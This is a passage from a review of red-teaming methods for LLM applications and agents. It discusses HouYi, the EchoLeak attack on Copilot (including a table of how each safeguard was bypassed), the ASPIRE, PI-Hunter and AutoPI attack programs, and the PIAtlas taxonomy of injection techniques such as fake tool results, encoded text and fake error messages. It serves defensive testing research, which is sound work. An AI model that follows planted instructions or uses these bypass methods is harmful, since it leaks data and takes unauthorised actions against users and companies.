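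Most of the attacks that failed did so for reasons that had little to do with security. A decision-making assistant treated an injected command as a decision to analyse and listed its pros and cons. Other applications displayed only output in a particular format, or timed out before a manipulated answer could appear. A tester replaying the same attacks would have recorded these applications as passing, but an attack suited to the application might still have worked.

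Liu and colleagues then built HouYi, a program that studies an application before attacking it. HouYi first sends sample questions based on the application's documentation. A language model uses the replies to infer the application's purpose, the kind of input it takes and the format of its output. HouYi then writes an attack in three parts: an ordinary request that suits the application, text that makes the original task seem finished, and the attacker's own request. If the attack fails, HouYi changes the first two parts and tries again.

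Liu and colleagues tested 36 applications, including the ten from the pilot, and reported that 31 (86.1%) were vulnerable. Ten vendors confirmed the findings, so the total rests partly on the researchers' own judgment. It is difficult to judge from outside whether an attack worked, because a model asked for its system prompt may invent one.

HouYi's success can't be credited to reconnaissance alone, since the program also had new attack techniques and could retry after a failure. Its 86.1% success rate is only of historical interest, because it comes from direct injection against applications running on 2023 models, and many of the attacks aimed to copy the system prompt or use the vendor's model for free. The pilot's explanation of why attacks fail is still more relevant than the rate.

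### EchoLeak, a chain in a real product

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw, later named EchoLeak, that let attackers steal data through Copilot. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before Aim published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's account. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about internal business, it retrieves the email along with company documents and follows the instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential data. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

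| Safeguard | What it stopped | How the attack got past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector for injected instructions | Text that openly gave Copilot orders | The email looked like a business request to a person |
| Filter on links in answers | Links in the usual format | The model wrote the link in another format |
| Browser rule on images | Images from unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft service fetched the outside address |

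The browser rule would have passed a simple test because it blocked images from the attacker's own site, but an approved service could still act as a go-between. The link filter is a less clear example of a flaw between components, because a thorough test of the filter alone, with every link format, would have caught its weakness.

Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to five entries in OWASP's 2023 list, including prompt injection, excessive agency and insecure output handling. A team could therefore have tested all five risks separately without discovering that the weaknesses formed a chain. Aim's researchers found it in stages. According to the timeline, they analysed the list of approved sites, explored a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and then found a better one through Teams, its chat service. This single success doesn't show how often staged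 testing finds such chains or how many hours it takes.

Among other fixes, Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to obey it. The adaptive attacks on Spotlighting, a similar defence, make this look weak. Reddy and Gujral's proposal for stricter rules on what the browser can load is more promising, because it can block the attack path even when an attacker has fooled the model.

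### How ASPIRE searches for paths

ASPIRE, built mainly by researchers at Google, is an attack program that automates the search for influence paths. It is meant for developers testing their own agents. On the support assistant, it would work roughly as follows.

1. Before attacking, ASPIRE reads the assistant's description and tool definitions. It lists the places where strangers can put text (emails, help articles and order records), the tools that read that text, and the tools that can do harm, such as the refund function.
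2. It links these into a graph of possible paths. One path might run from a delivery note through the order lookup and the model's planning to a refund. Each link has a status, such as untested, supported or blocked.
3. Two language-model "experts" choose what to test. One looks for new paths while the other confirms and extends promising ones. Each test outline names a harm, a place to plant text and a method of manipulation.
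4. Another component writes the planted text and a harmless user request, such as a question about an order, that should make the assistant read it.
5. ASPIRE runs the test on a copy of the assistant. Fixed rules check whether the harm occurred, and a language model helps to diagnose where a failed attempt stopped. A success counts only if the log connects the planted text to the harm.
6. The result updates the graph, and the next round begins.

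A run has eight rounds of up to 16 tests. ASPIRE also saves general lessons for later runs, such as when to stop trying an entry point. Saving these lessons raised its success rate by about seven percentage points on average.

The graph records information that a pass rate omits. In an example from He and colleagues, an agent reads a planted calendar entry in all four tests and sends an unauthorised email in two. A confirmation step blocks another route, and the route into the agent's memory remains untested. A scanner would report two successes in four attempts. The graph also shows that the agent read the planted text in every test and that memory should be tested next.

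He and colleagues compared ASPIRE with three other attack programs in the simulated workplaces of AgentDojo and in AgentDyn, a newer set that covers shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. In the results below, Gemini 3.7 Flash powered both the attackers and the target agent. The ASR is the share of tests that caused the intended harm.

| Attack program | How it chooses its next attack | ASR on AgentDojo | ASR on AgentDyn |
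| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form attacker | A general-purpose agent revises its own tests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentXploit | Refines planted text after each result | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VeriGrey | Uses the sequence of tools the target called | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| ASPIRE | Uses the graph and two experts | 52.4% | 37.8% |
| ASPIRE without the two experts | Uses the graph and one general model | 34.7% | 25.2% |
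| ASPIRE without the graph | Has no model of possible paths | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the successful attacks used entry points that are easy to overlook. In a simulated Slack workspace, the planted text was in the title of a channel with no messages. The agent read the title and invited outsiders to the workspace. In a GitHub environment, an agent registered an attacker's access key, which would have let the attacker back in after the session ended. A tester who checks only the immediate reply could easily miss that harm.

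### Why 52.4% against 0.7% isn't a fair race

The three baseline programs also adapt their attacks, so the table doesn't compare fixed tests with adaptive ones. The main difference is that the baselines varied the planted text in preset tasks, while ASPIRE also chose the harm, the user's request and where to plant the text.

Testers who write the user's request have a considerable advantage over real attackers, who usually can't choose the request but can leave text in place and wait for a suitable one. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the user asks an agent to review a calendar and handle any follow-ups, which invites the agent to act on whatever it finds there. A user who asked only for tomorrow's appointments would give an attacker less opportunity.

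ASPIRE also spends part of each run on paths that have already shown promise, which would tend to raise its success rate. The 52.4% is the share of ASPIRE's own tests that worked, so it doesn't measure how likely a planted instruction is to succeed in ordinary use.

He and colleagues could reasonably reply that developers want to know about any harmful path, including those no benchmark author thought of. For that purpose, the number of distinct flaws matters more than the success rate. ASPIRE found up to 96 successful combinations of harm, method and entry point, but these may not be 96 separate flaws. If two methods can each trigger the same unauthorised email from either a calendar or a mailbox, that counts as four combinations, yet one permission check on the email tool might block all four. The OpenMRS study had a similar problem with counting cross-site scripting flaws.

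The baselines scored near zero partly because the target model was stronger. Against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGrey averaged 67.8% on AgentDojo by a slightly different measure of success, so it evidently can break agents. Its much lower score on the newer model fits CAISI's finding that old attacks can make a model look safer than it is. A fairer experiment would give every program the same harms and let either all or none of them write the user's request. Without that experiment, nobody can tell how much of ASPIRE's lead comes from its reconnaissance.

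Success fell to 0.0% in all seven environments when the graph was removed, which shows that ASPIRE needs its graph. He and colleagues conclude more broadly that a language model can't find valid multi-step paths without a model of the agent's structure. That conclusion is too strong, because ASPIRE's experts depend on the graph to choose their tests. Removing it may have stopped the program from working properly, not just withheld information about the agent's structure. A better control would keep a plain list of entry points and tools but leave out the links and the evidence from earlier tests.

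ASPIRE also succeeded in 42.0% to 51.0% of its AgentDojo tests against an agent with one of three defences. In the simulated office, its success rate rose from 35.4% with no defence to 47.7% with Spotlighting. He and colleagues suggest that Spotlighting's markers may help the model understand the planted text, or that clear refusals may direct the search elsewhere. Chance could explain some of the rise, because each run includes at most 128 tests.

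### A more direct test of reconnaissance

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), an earlier program from an overlapping group, provides a less dramatic but more informative comparison. It starts with an agent whose documents, emails or other sources already contain planted instructions, and tries to find them by sending the agent realistic requests. For the support assistant, it might send one customer question that requires a help article and another that requires an order record.

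The program first maps the agent's tools and sources, then writes requests aimed at each source. It reads the log of each run for signs of an injection and adjusts its next requests. Once it finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that source or instruction so the search doesn't keep returning to the same place.

PI-Hunter's main measure is recall, the share of planted items it finds. Recall differs from ASR because an agent can reveal an instruction without obeying it. With an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest planted attacks on AgentDojo, PI-Hunter found 83% of the poisoned sources, compared with 26% for a free-form attacker.

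He and colleagues also changed only the way the program wrote its first requests. Broad requests about the agent's general area of work found 19% of the poisoned sources, requests based on a description of all the sources together found 35%, and separate requests for each source found 48%. Because only the requests changed, this comparison isolates the use of reconnaissance much better than ASPIRE's missing graph does. It also suggests that testers have to turn each part of a map into a test, rather than just have the map.

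Feedback also improved recall, which was 32% when the program always changed its requests in the same way, 36% when it picked changes at random, and 48% when it used the previous log. These percentages are lower than the 83% because the target in these experiments was an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The benefit varies by defense. With the detector PIGuard in place, PI-Hunter found only 19% of the planted instructions on AgentDojo, though the free-form attacker found none. With MELON, the free-form attacker found slightly more than PI-Hunter, 43% against 40%. He and colleagues haven't tested PI-Hunter on live applications. Its task is also artificial in that somebody had already planted the instructions. It wouldn't find the fake returns address unless a tester or an attacker had first posted the comment.

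### Reconnaissance from outside

ASPIRE and PI-Hunter start with information that developers have about their own agents, but an outside tester may have only a chat window. *Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a framework for this situation that probes an agent, builds a profile from what it learns, and uses the profile to write stronger indirect injections. The paper argues that testers should repeat reconnaissance at each step, as they do in ordinary penetration testing. It evaluates the framework on agent-security benchmarks and a real coding agent. The framework starts closer to an attacker's position than ASPIRE does, so it is a better guide to what a stranger could learn, but it is a less natural choice for a developer who can read the tool definitions directly.

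Testers can sometimes learn a great deal about an agent without seeing its code. SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025) tested a program that does this by questioning the agent about its abilities. In the best runs, the program identified every tool of a deliberately vulnerable practice agent, and did so again after the researcher added Gmail tools. The test also included an agent with no tools, to check whether the program would report nonexistent ones, since a model can invent tools as easily as it can invent a system prompt.

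Testers can also map an agent's inputs by watching it work. *MUZZLE* (2026) does this for agents that browse the web. Its program first gives the agent a harmless task in a sandbox, records the pages and elements the agent encounters, and ranks the places where planted text might have the most influence. This map includes what the agent reads even if the developers forgot to document it, but it may leave out anything the agent doesn't encounter during the task.

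Vendors already sell this approach. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* reports that an agent received a risk score of 11 out of 100 when tested with the company's stored attacks, and 71 when scanned using a profile of the agent. The second scan found fraudulent withdrawals and access to other customers' accounts. The company is promoting its own product with its own risk score, and it credits both knowledge of the system and persistent adaptive attempts, so the example can't show what the profile alone contributed. The findings are more meaningful than the scores because a developer can reproduce and fix each failure.

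### What human testers add

People are still good at breaking agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They attacked agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and succeeded 8,648 times across 41 scenarios, an ASR of about 3.2% by attempt. The figures closely match those of the recent contest CAISI described, so both accounts probably concern the same event.

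The difference between this 3.2% and ASPIRE's 52.4% doesn't establish that the program is a better tester, because the targets were different and the contest counted every experiment by every participant, including beginners. ASPIRE could also abandon an unpromising harm and choose another.

Contests of this kind also reveal little about human reconnaissance, because the organisers do much of it. In the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025, participants had to make anonymous agents with simulated tools carry out specific harmful behaviours. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) explains that they could attack through the chat or plant text in data the agent would read. The organisers did not ask them to find out which harms mattered to a business.

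The contest run by Nasr and colleagues also defined success differently for people and programs. Human attackers had to make the agent finish both the user's task and the attacker's, while automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's. The human participants' lead over the search program is therefore more impressive than it first appears. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which rewards trimming a known attack and is of little use to a team looking for new entry points.

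The attacks people find may work only on particular models. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen models but on none of the closed commercial models in the contest. A team that added those 95 to its fixed test set and ran them on a closed model might see none succeed and learn almost nothing. The organisers plan further contests with quarterly updates because test sets go out of date.

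EchoLeak is better evidence of what people can add to reconnaissance. The people who found it had to understand how Copilot chose documents, how a browser loaded images, and how an unrelated Microsoft service handled web addresses. Automated attackers may learn to do this too, and the contest results don't rule it out. But a program can find an attack that combines these parts only if its test environment includes all of them, while a human tester can notice that one is missing and ask the developers for it.

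### When the first map is wrong

Reconnaissance can also mislead. HouYi infers how an application works from its answers to questions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the inference may be wrong. A testing program that misclassified the support assistant as a plain question-answering bot could spend all its time extracting help articles and never try to get a refund.

A developer's diagram can be wrong too. In the earlier example, the shop's developers had left the saved summaries off theirs. An attack program that relied on it could test every path shown and still miss the late-refund attack. The testers found the summaries only because they checked the logs, which didn't depend on the developers' memory.

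The map may also end too soon. ASPIRE follows paths to an action, a change in stored data or the agent's final answer. In EchoLeak, the data leaked after Copilot had answered, when the employee's software loaded the image. A tester whose map stopped at the answer might have noticed a strange link without realising that it could leak data automatically.

For the same reason, a high coverage figure can be misleading. ASPIRE found successful attacks through all 27 of the places in its test environments where outside text could enter, and through 60 of the 61 tools for reading that text. But these totals count only the places and tools that the researchers had identified, so in a real application they would leave out a forgotten entry point. On AgentDyn, ASPIRE's successful attacks used only 27 of the 63 tools that could take an action. He and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps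 an agent must complete before it can use many of them. The other 36 may be safe or may need a longer attack, and He and colleagues rightly don't treat a failed attempt as proof of security.

Automated testing can correct some of these mistakes. ASPIRE can propose new harms during a run, including ones suggested by unexpected changes. But if its copy of the support assistant doesn't save summaries, no amount of feedback will reveal an attack that depends on them.

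Developers of programs that attack ordinary websites face the same difficulty, because an error in reconnaissance carries over into every later step. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) proposes scoring the two stages separately. Evaluators check whether the program identifies the right flaw, then give it the correct information and see whether it can carry out the attack. A team could test the support assistant in a similar way, running the attack program once with the map the program made and once with a map corrected from the logs. If the late-refund attack succeeds only on the second run, the team needs better reconnaissance rather than more attacks based on the first map.

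## How do coverage and depth trade off when the budget is fixed?

Even a correct map usually shows more paths than a team can test. In the support assistant, the four entry points from the delivery-note test and the three consequential actions make 12 paths, not counting the saved summaries. An attacker can word an instruction in countless ways on each path. A team with a budget of 300 attempts has to decide whether to spread them across all the paths or concentrate them on a few.

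### What a coverage figure counts

Suppose the team sends 300 emails, each with an instruction in the body asking for a late refund, and varies the style of the instruction as much as it can. The coverage of these tests depends on what the team chooses to count.

| Set | What the team tested | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP's ten risks for 2026 | Prompt injection and excessive agency | 20% |
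| Six classes of injection technique | All six | 100% |
| 12 paths from an entry point to an action | Email body to refund | 8% |

All three figures are correct, so a claim of "full coverage" is meaningful only if the team names the set it covered. The choice of set can also hide a large difference in findings. On OpenMRS, scripted testing covered two more risk categories than exploratory testing but found a fifth as many flaws. Likewise, ASPIRE's coverage looks nearly complete for tools that read outside text but much lower for tools that take actions.

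Coverage can also mean either the share of items tested or the share broken. ASPIRE counts an item only after an attack succeeds, so its coverage falls as an application gets safer. The share tested doesn't have this problem, but a team can raise it by making one weak attempt per item.

### PIAtlas, a list of attack techniques

The six classes in the table come from PIAtlas, a taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*. They start with a fixed request, such as making an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address, and consider what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They identify six things, one for each decision they think a model makes before it acts on an instruction. This is a simplified account of how models behave, and they call six a working approximation.

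The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. For example, one structural spoofing technique is faking a tool's result, and one of its sub-techniques is faking an error message.

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 public benchmarks to see which classes existing tests use. They also labelled 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. A template can belong to several classes.

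| Class | What the attacker changes | Share of benchmark templates | Share of contest templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself, for instance by cancelling earlier instructions | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for instance with a fake system label | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is to a filter, for instance by encoding it | 5% | 69% |
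| Social engineering | The reason to comply, for instance by claiming authority | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, for instance by declaring a game or a special mode | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply, for instance by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

The benchmarks commonly used to evaluate agent defences are narrower than the benchmark column suggests. Of the six classes of manipulation, AgentDojo's templates cover four and InjecAgent's cover two. Neither includes scenario framing. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo without having been tested against two of the classes.

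A language model assigned the labels, and the first author checked 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed closely on classes, but a single human checker can't show whether other people would agree. The contest column needs more caution because it comes from one event and mostly shows what people tried against a defended assistant, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a similar contest achieved their goal. The column is still a good reason to add obfuscated attacks to a test set that has almost none.

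PIAtlas deliberately leaves out the attacker's goal and how the text arrives. This keeps the classes tidy but omits much of what matters in an application. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that none used more than three classes. In many of them, the decisive trick was in the delivery, such as hiding text from human readers or leaking data through an image link. A team could use all 34 techniques in the email body and never discover that the delivery note reaches the model.

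### Why omitting a class overstates robustness

An application is only as robust as its weakest point, so an average over the attacks a team happened to choose can mislead. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express this as an inequality. Let *C* be the full set of attack classes and *S* the classes that an evaluation includes. For a given target, let *R*(*c*) be its survival rate against the best attacker who may use only class *c*, meaning the share of scenarios that this attacker fails to break. Then

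min {*R*(*c*) : *c* in *S*} ≥ min {*R*(*c*) : *c* in *C*}.

The lowest survival rate among the tested classes is at least as high as the lowest among all classes. The two are equal only if one of the tested classes has the lowest rate overall.

Suppose the support assistant withstands claims of authority in 90% of scenarios, encoded text in 85% and fake tool results in 40%. A team that tests only the first two will report a worst case of 85%, when the true figure is 40%. Even 40% may overstate the assistant's resistance, because a real attacker can try more than one class. If fake tool results and encoded text break different scenarios, an attacker who tries both will break more scenarios than with either class alone.

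The inequality holds for any set of numbers, since adding items to a list cannot raise its minimum, so it can't be used to estimate how large the overstatement is in practice. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. It survived in only 36% against an attacker restricted to faking conversation turns, a form of structural spoofing.

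This example differs slightly from the inequality. The general attacker could presumably fake turns too, so the weakest class wasn't excluded, but the attacker didn't pursue that technique far enough. A tester can therefore miss a weakness even in a class listed as tested, much as the OpenMRS scripts missed nearly all the cross-site scripting.

### How to divide 300 attempts

A small calculation shows what each choice costs. Suppose there are 30 risks, each with exactly one flaw, and every attempt on a risk finds its flaw with probability *p* = 0.02. By the same reasoning as for repeated runs of one attack, *k* independent attempts find the flaw with probability

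1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Plan for 300 attempts | Chance of finding each flaw tested | Expected flaws found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 on each of 30 risks | 18% | 5.5 |
| 30 on each of 10 risks | 45% | 4.5 |
| 100 on each of 3 risks | 87% | 2.6 |

Spreading the attempts finds about twice as many flaws as concentrating them on three risks, because repeated attempts on the same risk have diminishing returns. The first attempt on a risk adds two percentage points to the chance of finding its flaw, while the 101st adds about a quarter of a point because the tester has probably found the flaw by then.

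Reconnaissance can reverse the result. Suppose it shows that three particular risks have flaws but leaves the other 27 uncertain. A hundred attempts on each of the three still find 2.6 flaws on average. Spreading the same attempts evenly across all 30 risks does better only if at least 12 of the other 27 have flaws. If only three of them do, spreading finds about 1.1 flaws on average.

Learning from failures also favours depth. Suppose a tester learns enough from ten failed attempts on a risk to raise the success rate on that risk from 2% to 10%. Thirty attempts on each of ten risks would then find about nine flaws. Ten attempts on each of 30 risks would still find about 5.5, because the tester would move on before using what they had learned. Working on only three risks remains a poor choice if the aim is to find many flaws, because the tester could find at most three.

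Preparation effort has a similar effect. A new entry point may need its own test documents, accounts and logging. If preparing each risk takes as much effort as 20 attempts, the team doesn't have the budget to prepare all 30, even before testing any of them. Its best plan is to test about five risks with 40 attempts each, which would find about 2.8 flaws.

The calculation counts every flaw equally, but the shop would rather find one wrongful refund than five rude replies. It also assumes the same success rate everywhere, which is probably unrealistic, since CAISI's repeated attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. A team could use its first few attempts on each risk to find the easy flaws, then decide which of the remaining risks deserve more work.

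### What zero successes prove

Spreading attack attempts thinly makes a clean result much weaker evidence of safety. If *k* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

| Clean attempts | Success rate still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

When a team makes ten clean attempts on each of 30 risks, the last row applies to the average success rate across all the risks, but not to the rate for each one. An attack that works 26% of the time on the delivery note and never elsewhere would have an average success rate of 0.9%, which is within the limit, but the shop would lose money on about one such email in four.

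These limits apply only to the attacks the team tried, as with any clean scan, so a hundred clean repeats of one email are strong evidence only about that email.

### Exploring and exploiting in ASPIRE

ASPIRE directly compares broad and narrow searching, because He and colleagues ran its path-finding expert, which explores, and its follow-up expert, which exploits, both separately and together. When the follow-up expert ran alone, it could use only the candidates from the initial reconnaissance.

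| Search | Distinct vulnerabilities | ASR by test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploring only | 81 | 40.0% |
| Exploiting only | 24 | 45.5% |
| Both together | 96 | 52.4% |

Each vulnerability is a combination of a harm, a method and an entry point, so several may share one cause. A team comparing only success rates would have chosen exploiting over exploring, even though exploiting found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities.

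The combined search did best on both measures. He and colleagues attribute this to the two experts working well together, but they don't report how many tests the single-expert searches ran. Each expert normally proposes up to half of a run's tests, so one working alone with its usual quota would have run at most 64, compared with 128 for the pair. The combined search may have done better simply because it ran more tests.

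The two experts could have found 96 vulnerabilities without helping each other, since running them separately and merging their findings would give between 81 and 105, depending on the overlap. The 52.4% success rate is better evidence that they help each other, because merging separate runs would give a rate between 40.0% and 45.5%. Exploiting probably becomes easier when the other expert keeps supplying new successes to extend. This comparison is still a little uncertain, because the 52.4% is for AgentDojo alone, while the 96 appears to include vulnerabilities from AgentDyn as well.

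Success rate and coverage also rank defences differently. PIGuard reduced ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON reduced it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed more distinct vulnerabilities, leaving 78 of 96, compared with 84 under PIGuard. A developer who looked only at the success rate could conclude that MELON had almost no effect.

Coverage also costs more in complicated applications. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker, ASPIRE spent about $0.51 per confirmed vulnerability on AgentDojo and $2.00 on the more complicated AgentDyn, so a fixed budget would find about a quarter as many vulnerabilities on AgentDyn.

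### How AutoPI searches

ASPIRE varies the path, while AutoPI, the program that Damianakis and Psounis built on PIAtlas, keeps the path fixed and varies the technique. Each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the benchmark specifies where the planted text goes. AutoPI then runs up to three phases.

1. **Seed.** It can begin with a fixed attack, such as the template that comes with AgentDojo.
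2. **Sweep.** A language model writes one short attack for each of 132 sub-techniques. (This version of the list has one entry more than the published taxonomy.)
3. **Refinement.** A second role, the judge, reads the log of each failed attempt and identifies why it failed, for instance because the agent treated the text as data. The first model then writes new variants that keep the same sub-technique.

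In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise a web article and send the summary to a colleague, while the attacker wants the agent to send the colleague a phishing link. The seventh attempt succeeded. It imitated an error message reporting that the summary had failed and offering the link as a fallback.

AutoPI has considerable advantages over a real attacker. It receives the user's task and, after each failure, the agent's tool calls, and it can make hundreds of attempts without anyone blocking it. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their success rates don't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

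They tested three versions. The first makes one seed attempt and then tries each of 132 sub-techniques once, for up to 133 attempts per scenario. The second also refines every failed sub-technique attack three times, which raises the limit to 529. The third skips the sub-technique sweep and spends up to 600 attempts refining the seed. All three stop at the first success in a scenario.

The targets were agents running on two recent models, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Haiku 5.5. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of 949 scenarios on Qwen and 4.1% of 97 scenarios on Haiku. A team that ran only this attack would have considered both fairly safe.

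### What the sweep gained and lost

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other adaptive programs. PIMiner builds a library of attack strategies in advance, Climbing the Hill trains an attacking model against increasingly resistant targets, and AutoDojo rewrites attacks during the test. The table gives results for Qwen on AgentDojo. A technique counts if it appeared in at least one successful attack.

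| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 | GPU-seconds per attempt, including training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed attack | 10.4% | 5 | not reported |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 14.5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | at least 4.7 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2%, on the three easier suites only | 21 | 2.9 |
| AutoPI, sweep only | 24.4% | 26 | 0.6 |
| AutoPI, sweep and refinement | 42.9% | 31 | 0.6 |
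| AutoPI, refinement of the seed | 68.2% | 20 | 0.6 |

The last two versions of AutoPI provide the best test of the trade-off because they share the same target, attacking model and software. With a limit of 529 attempts per scenario, refining the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while combining the sweep with refinement broke 42.9% using 31. Refining the seed had produced all 20 of its techniques by the 100th attempt, so the several hundred attempts that followed broke more scenarios but revealed no new techniques. The combined version had found 24 techniques by then and kept finding more.

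Refinement did so well partly because the seed was strong. It was written for AgentDojo and already worked in one scenario out of ten. When Damianakis and Psounis used the same seed on IPI Arena, a different benchmark with 41 scenarios, it broke none of them. Refining it broke 12, while the sweep and refinement broke 14. A difference of two scenarios is too small to be conclusive, but it is consistent with the idea that depth helps most when a tester starts with an attack that nearly works. For the shop, that might be an attack that succeeded before the last update.

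In a comparison that gave most of the programs roughly the same total computing power, including training, Climbing the Hill broke nearly twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's sweep and refinement. AutoPI's low cost per attempt therefore doesn't make it the cheapest way to break an agent. AutoPI is the better choice for somebody who wants many different techniques, but they would need to let it continue after the first success, since stopping early leaves the later techniques on its list untested.

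The results against Haiku are much less informative because every method broke very few scenarios. AutoPI's sweep and refinement broke six of the 97, compared with five each for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill and four for the fixed attack. On the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo could run, AutoPI broke six and AutoDojo four. The paper's percentages are accurate, but its 20% to 50% higher success rate comes from one or two extra scenarios, and its 25% to 400% higher coverage comes from reaching five classes, compared with four for the best rival and one for the weakest.

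### Does AutoPI mark its own homework?

AutoPI generates attacks from PIAtlas, a list of techniques, and its coverage score counts techniques from the same list. A high score could therefore mean only that AutoPI followed the list. Damianakis and Psounis check for this in several ways.

First, they had a language model label the technique used in the first successful attack in each broken scenario, showing it only the attack's text and not the technique AutoPI was meant to use. The model labelled each attack three times, and a label counted if at least two of the three agreed. Of the successful sweep attacks they labelled, 73% showed the sub-technique AutoPI was meant to use, so the labels weren't just copies of its instructions.

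A program that breaks more scenarios has more chances to show a new technique, so they then compared equal numbers of successes. In samples of 98 successes, AutoPI's sweep and refinement averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI still led, but its advantage over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to two and a half.

A final test measured variety without PIAtlas, by removing the attacker's goal from each text, converting the texts to embeddings and measuring how far apart they were. With one embedding model, AutoPI's and PIMiner's attacks were about equally varied, and with another, PIMiner's were more varied. AutoPI's attacks were more varied with both models only in scenarios that the fixed attack hadn't already broken.

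These checks support a weaker claim than the headline result of 31 techniques against 22. AutoPI probably does find a wider range of attacks, especially where the obvious one fails, but part of its lead comes from the taxonomy. The scoring also works against AutoPI in one respect. The fixed attack is a single template but counts as five techniques because it combines several tricks. An attacker who packs many tricks into each text can therefore get a high coverage score from very few successes.

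AutoPI's sweep and refinement found 31 techniques that worked against Qwen, and the other three programs got the remaining three to work. Every technique on the list therefore succeeded at least once, so none was safe to leave out in advance.

### Count what the developers will fix

Both studies found that a narrow search can have a higher success rate, while a broad one finds more kinds of failure. The agreement is loose, because ASPIRE's success rate is the share of tests that worked and AutoPI's is the share of scenarios eventually broken. ASPIRE's single combined search had the highest success rate and found the most kinds of failure, whereas AutoPI needed two separate runs, with 1.75 times the computing power, to break 70.6% of scenarios using 32 techniques.

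Both studies tested automated attackers on simulated agents, so neither measured what a human team would find. A program can switch techniques with almost no effort, whereas a person has to prepare for each new risk, which favours depth. But a person testing the delivery note may also notice that the help articles have the same weakness. The exact ratios in these studies are therefore a poor basis for dividing a human team's hours.

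What to cover should depend on the likely fix. If a developer plans to train the model or tune a filter, variety of technique matters a great deal. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers added attacks built mostly on two templates to a model's training. An unfamiliar family of attacks then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

If the likely fix is in ordinary code, testing a variety of paths matters more than testing a variety of techniques. Once the refund function enforces the 30-day limit, it rejects a late refund whichever of the 34 techniques worked on the model. Damianakis and Psounis offer some evidence for this from systems that restrict what an agent can do. They replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen in 351 scenarios, each once and unchanged, with one of three such systems in place. Between 2.6% and 8.3% still worked. An attacker who adapted would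 probably do better. The restrictions also reduced the agents' success at their normal tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

One late refund from the support assistant is enough to show that the function lacks a check. Until the developers fix it, trying other wordings to get a late refund would mostly confirm the same flaw, and the team could use those attempts on an untested path instead.

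## How can checklists and phases be combined in one testing programme?

A team can use a checklist to set the minimum it will test, and phased testing to decide where to go further. Nobody appears to have measured such a programme as a whole, so the evidence for it comes from studies of its parts. In tests of OpenMRS, scripted and exploratory testing each found flaws that the other missed. AutoPI's broad and narrow searches together broke slightly more scenarios than the better of the two did alone, but they also used more computing power.

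For the support assistant, the programme could run as follows. The details here and below are invented.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Set the minimum scope | The product's owner and a security lead | A list of risks, each with a definition of failure and a minimum number of attempts |
| 2. Map the application | Testers, with a developer who can show them the logs | A corrected list of entry points, tools and permissions, and a revised list of risks |
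| 3. Attack the worst paths in stages | Testers with skills in both AI and offensive security | Attacks that somebody else can reproduce, with their success rates |
| 4. Turn findings into tests | Developers, with the testers | A fix and at least one saved test for each finding |
| 5. Retest after changes | An automated system for saved tests, testers for new features | A dated record of what passed and failed |

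### Setting the minimum

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises companies to start by listing every AI system they operate. They should rate each one by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact, and give it a clear owner. If the shop has the support assistant and a tool that summarises product reviews for staff, the assistant should get most of the testing hours because it can move money.

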